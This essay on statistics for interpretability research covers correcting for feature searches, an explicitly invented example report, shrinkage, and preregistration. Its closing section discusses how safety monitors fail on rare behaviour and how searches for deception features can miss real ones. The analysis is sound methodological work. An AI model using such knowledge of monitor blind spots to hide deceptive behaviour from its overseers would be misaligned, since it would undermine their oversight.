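Readers can't correct for a search that a paper doesn't describe. If a paper reports only that a feature correlates with failure at 0.34, they can't tell whether that is impressive. The luckiest of 12,000 unrelated features would typically score higher than 0.34 with 100 prompts, but far lower with 600.

### An example report

This report describes an invented feature from a scan for features that predict when a model will fail arithmetic word problems.

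| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Feature 8,112 is active more often on problems that the model fails |
| Data for the scan | 600 separately written problems from one textbook, of which the model failed 240 |
| Candidates | 49,152 features from three layers, cut to 12,000 by dropping those active on under 5% or over 95% of problems, before looking at the labels |
| Choices | "Active" means above zero on any token. One definition of failure and one score (correlation), both fixed before the scan |
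| Null | 999 shuffles of the labels, with all 12,000 features scored each time. The median best score was 0.16, and 5% of best scores exceeded 0.19 |
| Result | The model failed 103 of the 150 problems where the feature was active (69%) and 137 of the other 450 (30%). Correlation 0.34, p = 0.001 |
| Runners-up | Four more features passed, at 0.32, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. The first of these is a near-copy of the winner. The sixth-best feature scored 0.18. A public file lists all 12,000 scores |
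| Held-out effect | On 400 problems from another textbook, the model failed 62 of 100 with the feature active and 98 of 300 without it. Difference 29 points, 95% interval 18 to 40 |
| Random models | The same scan on 20 random-weight models gave best scores of 0.18 to 0.25, so p = 1/21 |
| Confounds | Among held-out problems of similar length, the difference is 21 points (9 to 33). A word-counting classifier has an AUROC of 0.62 on the held-out problems, and the feature has 0.61 |
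| Ablation | On the 100 held-out problems with the feature active, failures fell from 62 to 59 (95% interval from 9 fewer to 3 more). Ablating 20 unrelated features with similar activity changed the count by between −4 and +5 |
| Failed predictions | The feature would beat the word-counting classifier. Ablation would prevent at least ten failures |

The match is not luck, though the difference in failure rates fell from 38 points to 29 on new problems, as we would expect from the winner's curse. Length explains part of the remaining difference, and word count predicts failure just as well as the feature does. The researcher can say that the feature predicts failure in two textbooks. She has no good evidence that the model recognises hard problems or that the feature makes it fail, though the search would have seemed to show both if she had left out the last three rows.

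For experiments that intervene on a model, Asiaee recommends also stating which prompts and interventions the average covers. A researcher who scanned many components should either correct the intervals or say that they are optimistic because she selected the top-scoring component. If several explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

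### How much statistics does interpretability need?

Some researchers want to explore freely and test only the claims they publish. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, make a good case for free exploration. A young field doesn't yet know which hypotheses to compare, so a researcher can measure something rigorously and learn nothing because the measure doesn't track what she cares about. On their own team, summary statistics for a change to SAE training looked promising until people inspected the features.

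Papers often present guesses from exploration as findings. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers in the field have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recommends recording which results came before the claim and which came after, saying how selectively the examples were chosen, and showing some random ones. He also advises doubting any exploratory result unless p is below 0.001. That threshold is sensible for a few dozen informal tests, but in a search of 24,576 unrelated features, about 25 would pass by chance.

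A bolder position is that a strong enough effect needs no correction. Olah and Jermyn come close to this, although they are writing about striking patterns rather than causal effects. They argue that Robert Hooke's discovery of cells through a microscope would have been just as sound if he had also looked at hundreds of dull things and not mentioned them. The arithmetic supports them, since a local p-value of 10^−20 is still only 10^−11 after multiplying by a billion candidates, which is too small for the correction to change the conclusion.

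But a large effect is not the same as a tiny p-value, as shown by the feature that produced five harmful answers out of 44 by luck. A large effect can also have an uninteresting explanation. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps. In Asiaee's experiments, a simplified image classifier that kept a random half of the units in one layer still agreed with the original 95% of the time under mild interventions. The same agreement from a carefully chosen half would therefore not show that the choice was better than random.

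Even a real, specific effect can mislead researchers about how a model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where patching changed a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. The patched direction combined two parts. One correlated with the concept but had no influence on the output, and the other could influence the output but was normally dormant. Patching used the signal from the first part to activate the second. Correcting for multiple testing would not have caught this, and neither would requiring a larger effect.

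*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this further and treats correction as the easy part. It separates four ways for an explanation to fail:

1. **Estimation error.** The result would change with different prompts, seeds or settings, or the researcher didn't correct for the search.
2. **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. For example, she may be looking for one feature when the model uses a curved relationship between many.
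3. **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the network with two pathways.
4. **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** She measures whether a feature predicts failure, then writes that the model uses it to decide.

More data helps only with the first error, which includes chance matches. Confounds and features with no causal effect usually lead to the fourth. A paper can easily address one error and commit another. Enkhbayar, for example, presents knockoffs as a solution to multiple comparisons, but also says they find features that are "computationally relevant" to behaviour, a claim the study never tested.

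The correction formulas are easy to apply, but deciding what counts as an independent observation is hard. The GPT-2 audit appeared to have 300 independent observations because it used 300 prompts, but those prompts involved only eight objects. Non-identifiability also matters only for some claims. If two features predict failure equally well, a researcher who just wants predictions can use either.

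A fourth camp would drop significance tests and estimate all the effects together. The statistician Andrew Gelman is its best-known advocate. Since effects are rarely exactly zero, he argues, researchers should ask how large each one is, and a multilevel model can answer this without a separate correction. The model treats the features' true correlations as draws from one distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average. If the true correlations average zero with a standard deviation of τ, and each measurement has a standard error of σ, the model multiplies each estimate by

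τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With 300 prompts, σ is about 0.058. If τ is 0.03, the multiplier is 0.21, and a winning correlation of 0.27 shrinks to 0.06. Shrinkage corrects directly for the winner's curse, which a threshold doesn't.

The weak point is the assumed distribution. Suppose nearly all features are unrelated to failure and one has a true correlation of 0.3 with it. A bell-curve model would shrink that one to about 0.06 as well. A distribution with heavier tails would shrink it much less, but the answer would depend on how heavy the researcher makes the tails, and the data provide little information about that. Multilevel models also don't adjust for confounds unless she includes them.

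*statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a post by a psychology researcher who works on interpretability, also emphasises effect sizes and grouped data but keeps p-values. In its example of grouped data, a simple classifier used a model's activations on single tokens to identify which of 50 answers each token came from, with over 90% accuracy against 2% for guessing. A probe for wrong answers could therefore score well just by recognising tokens from answers it had seen in training. The post also warns that effect sizes depend on the unit of measurement, since averaging over many tokens usually raises a correlation without making the relationship more important.

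The post cites replication attempts in psychology, where 74% of findings with p at or below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with p between 0.005 and 0.05. It advises interpretability researchers who get a p-value of 0.02 to collect more data, because more data is easy to get. They should test the new data separately or use a confidence sequence.

The choice between these camps hardly matters for one feature measured on fresh prompts, because reporting the effect with a 95% interval shows both its size and whether zero is plausible. The camps disagree more about how to treat the thousands of scores from the scan, and publishing all of those scores lets readers try either approach.

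### Preregistration

A researcher preregisters a study by recording her predictions and planned analysis before she sees the data. A registered report adds peer review at that point. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes how reviewers first assess the protocol and the researchers later report what happened when they followed it. Journals usually accept the study at the first stage, so a disappointing result doesn't stop publication.

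The registered report format seems to make a large difference. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers who have preregistered studies generally recommend it but report more stress and longer projects, and AI venues did not require preregistration.

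A few interpretability researchers have started to preregister. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases where a language model writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign, or the reverse, in the middle of a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers, a direction in activation space and the criteria for success, then froze these choices before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and the paper reports the six that failed.

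In Llama 3.3 70B, subtracting the direction corrected 13 of 14 held-out errors of one kind, while random directions had no effect. In Phi-4, the same method located the decision just as clearly, but subtracting the direction corrected almost no errors. Phi-4 appears to write the sign redundantly across about 15 layers. Finding where a model makes a decision is therefore not always enough to change it, which the Llama result alone would not have shown.

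Preregistration also shows how well researchers understand what they study. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors that steer a model towards a task, and predicted a range for the average score on each of 12 tasks. The paper counts six predictions as falsified and six as partly confirmed, but all 12 results were above the predicted range. For one task meant as a negative control, the prediction was at most 0.05 and the result was 0.47.

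Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied why a small model learns a grammatical rule and then loses it. They added a third verdict, "unscoreable", for predictions whose measuring instrument or intervention had failed a check. In one experiment, editing the training data also damaged unrelated abilities, so they discarded a prediction that would otherwise have counted as correct. This is reasonable if the rule for discarding results is fixed in advance, as theirs was. Otherwise, researchers could label failed predictions "unscoreable" to avoid counting them.

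Agarwal and colleagues kept their predictions in version control, as did Li and Sreedhar. A dated file helps, but *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) rightly distinguishes its own local records from registration with a third party, because a researcher could keep several private sets of predictions and publish the one that came true. Even a public registry can't prove that she hadn't already run the experiment, which is a bigger worry when an experiment takes ten minutes than when it takes two years. Testing her predictions on new prompts that someone else releases after she registers would largely solve this.

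*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that venues ask whether a study was preregistered and how many configurations the researchers tried, and present work that wasn't preregistered as exploratory. The same rule would suit interpretability because it doesn't restrict exploration. Even when a prediction is confirmed, the explanation behind it may be wrong. Nanda recalls predicting from theory which algorithm a small network would learn, and finding evidence that seemed to confirm it. Later work found that the network used a different algorithm based on similar mathematics.

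### Matching the evidence to the use

How much evidence a match needs depends on how people will use it. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence separately for describing a feature, predicting an outcome, explaining a mechanism and controlling a model. The table applies the same idea to four uses.

| Check | Suggesting a hypothesis | Publishing a mechanism | Building a monitor | Supporting a safety claim |
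|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account of the search | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correction for the search, or a test on fresh prompts | no | yes | yes, on realistic prompts | yes, on realistic prompts |
| Confound checks | no | yes | for confounds that could change in use | yes |
| Random models | no | if the claim is that training produced the match | no | no |
| Interventions with matched controls | no | yes | no | if the claim relies on a mechanism |
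| Tests of rival explanations | no | yes | no | if the claim relies on a mechanism |
| Comparison with simpler methods | no | no | yes | yes |
| Miss rate on known cases | no | no | yes | yes |
| Repeat for each new model version | no | no | yes | yes |

An uncorrected ranking is fine as a source of ideas, because a false hypothesis wastes only a few experiments. The invented feature is easily good enough for this use. Describing the search still matters, because the next person needs to know how sceptical to be.

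A published mechanism is a claim about how the model works, so prediction alone can't support it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. A zebra finch stops singing as soon as one brain region is temporarily silenced, but it recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The silencing experiment alone would suggest that the region is essential for singing, but silencing it had also disrupted the regions that depend on it. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave the same.

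Experiments that edit SAE features need an extra control. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction also deletes everything the SAE failed to reproduce. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding that missing part back, so that the edit is the only change.

A monitor only has to predict, so it can rely on a confound as long as the confound will still be present when the monitor is used. But it has to beat simpler methods, including a probe trained on the original activations with the same labels. The invented feature fails this test because counting words works just as well.

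A monitor must meet a much higher standard when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Only about one alert in 112 will be real. A test set with equal numbers of safe and dangerous conversations would hide this, so the researcher should report the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

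Safety claims are even harder to support because they are often claims that something is absent, such as a tendency to deceive users. A search may find no feature for deception because the SAE lacks one, or because the researcher used too few prompts to detect it. Strict corrections for multiple comparisons make a real feature even easier to miss. The researcher should therefore run the same search on models trained to have the problem and report how often she finds it. This gives only limited reassurance, since a problem that arose naturally could be harder to find than one that was trained in deliberately.

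Direct testing has limits too. If a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 independent, realistic conversations, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harm is about one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that has a million conversations a day could still have up to about 1,000 harmful ones. If the developer also claims that it could suppress the behaviour by editing a feature, it has to show this on the deployed model, because an intervention that works on Llama may do almost nothing to Phi-4.
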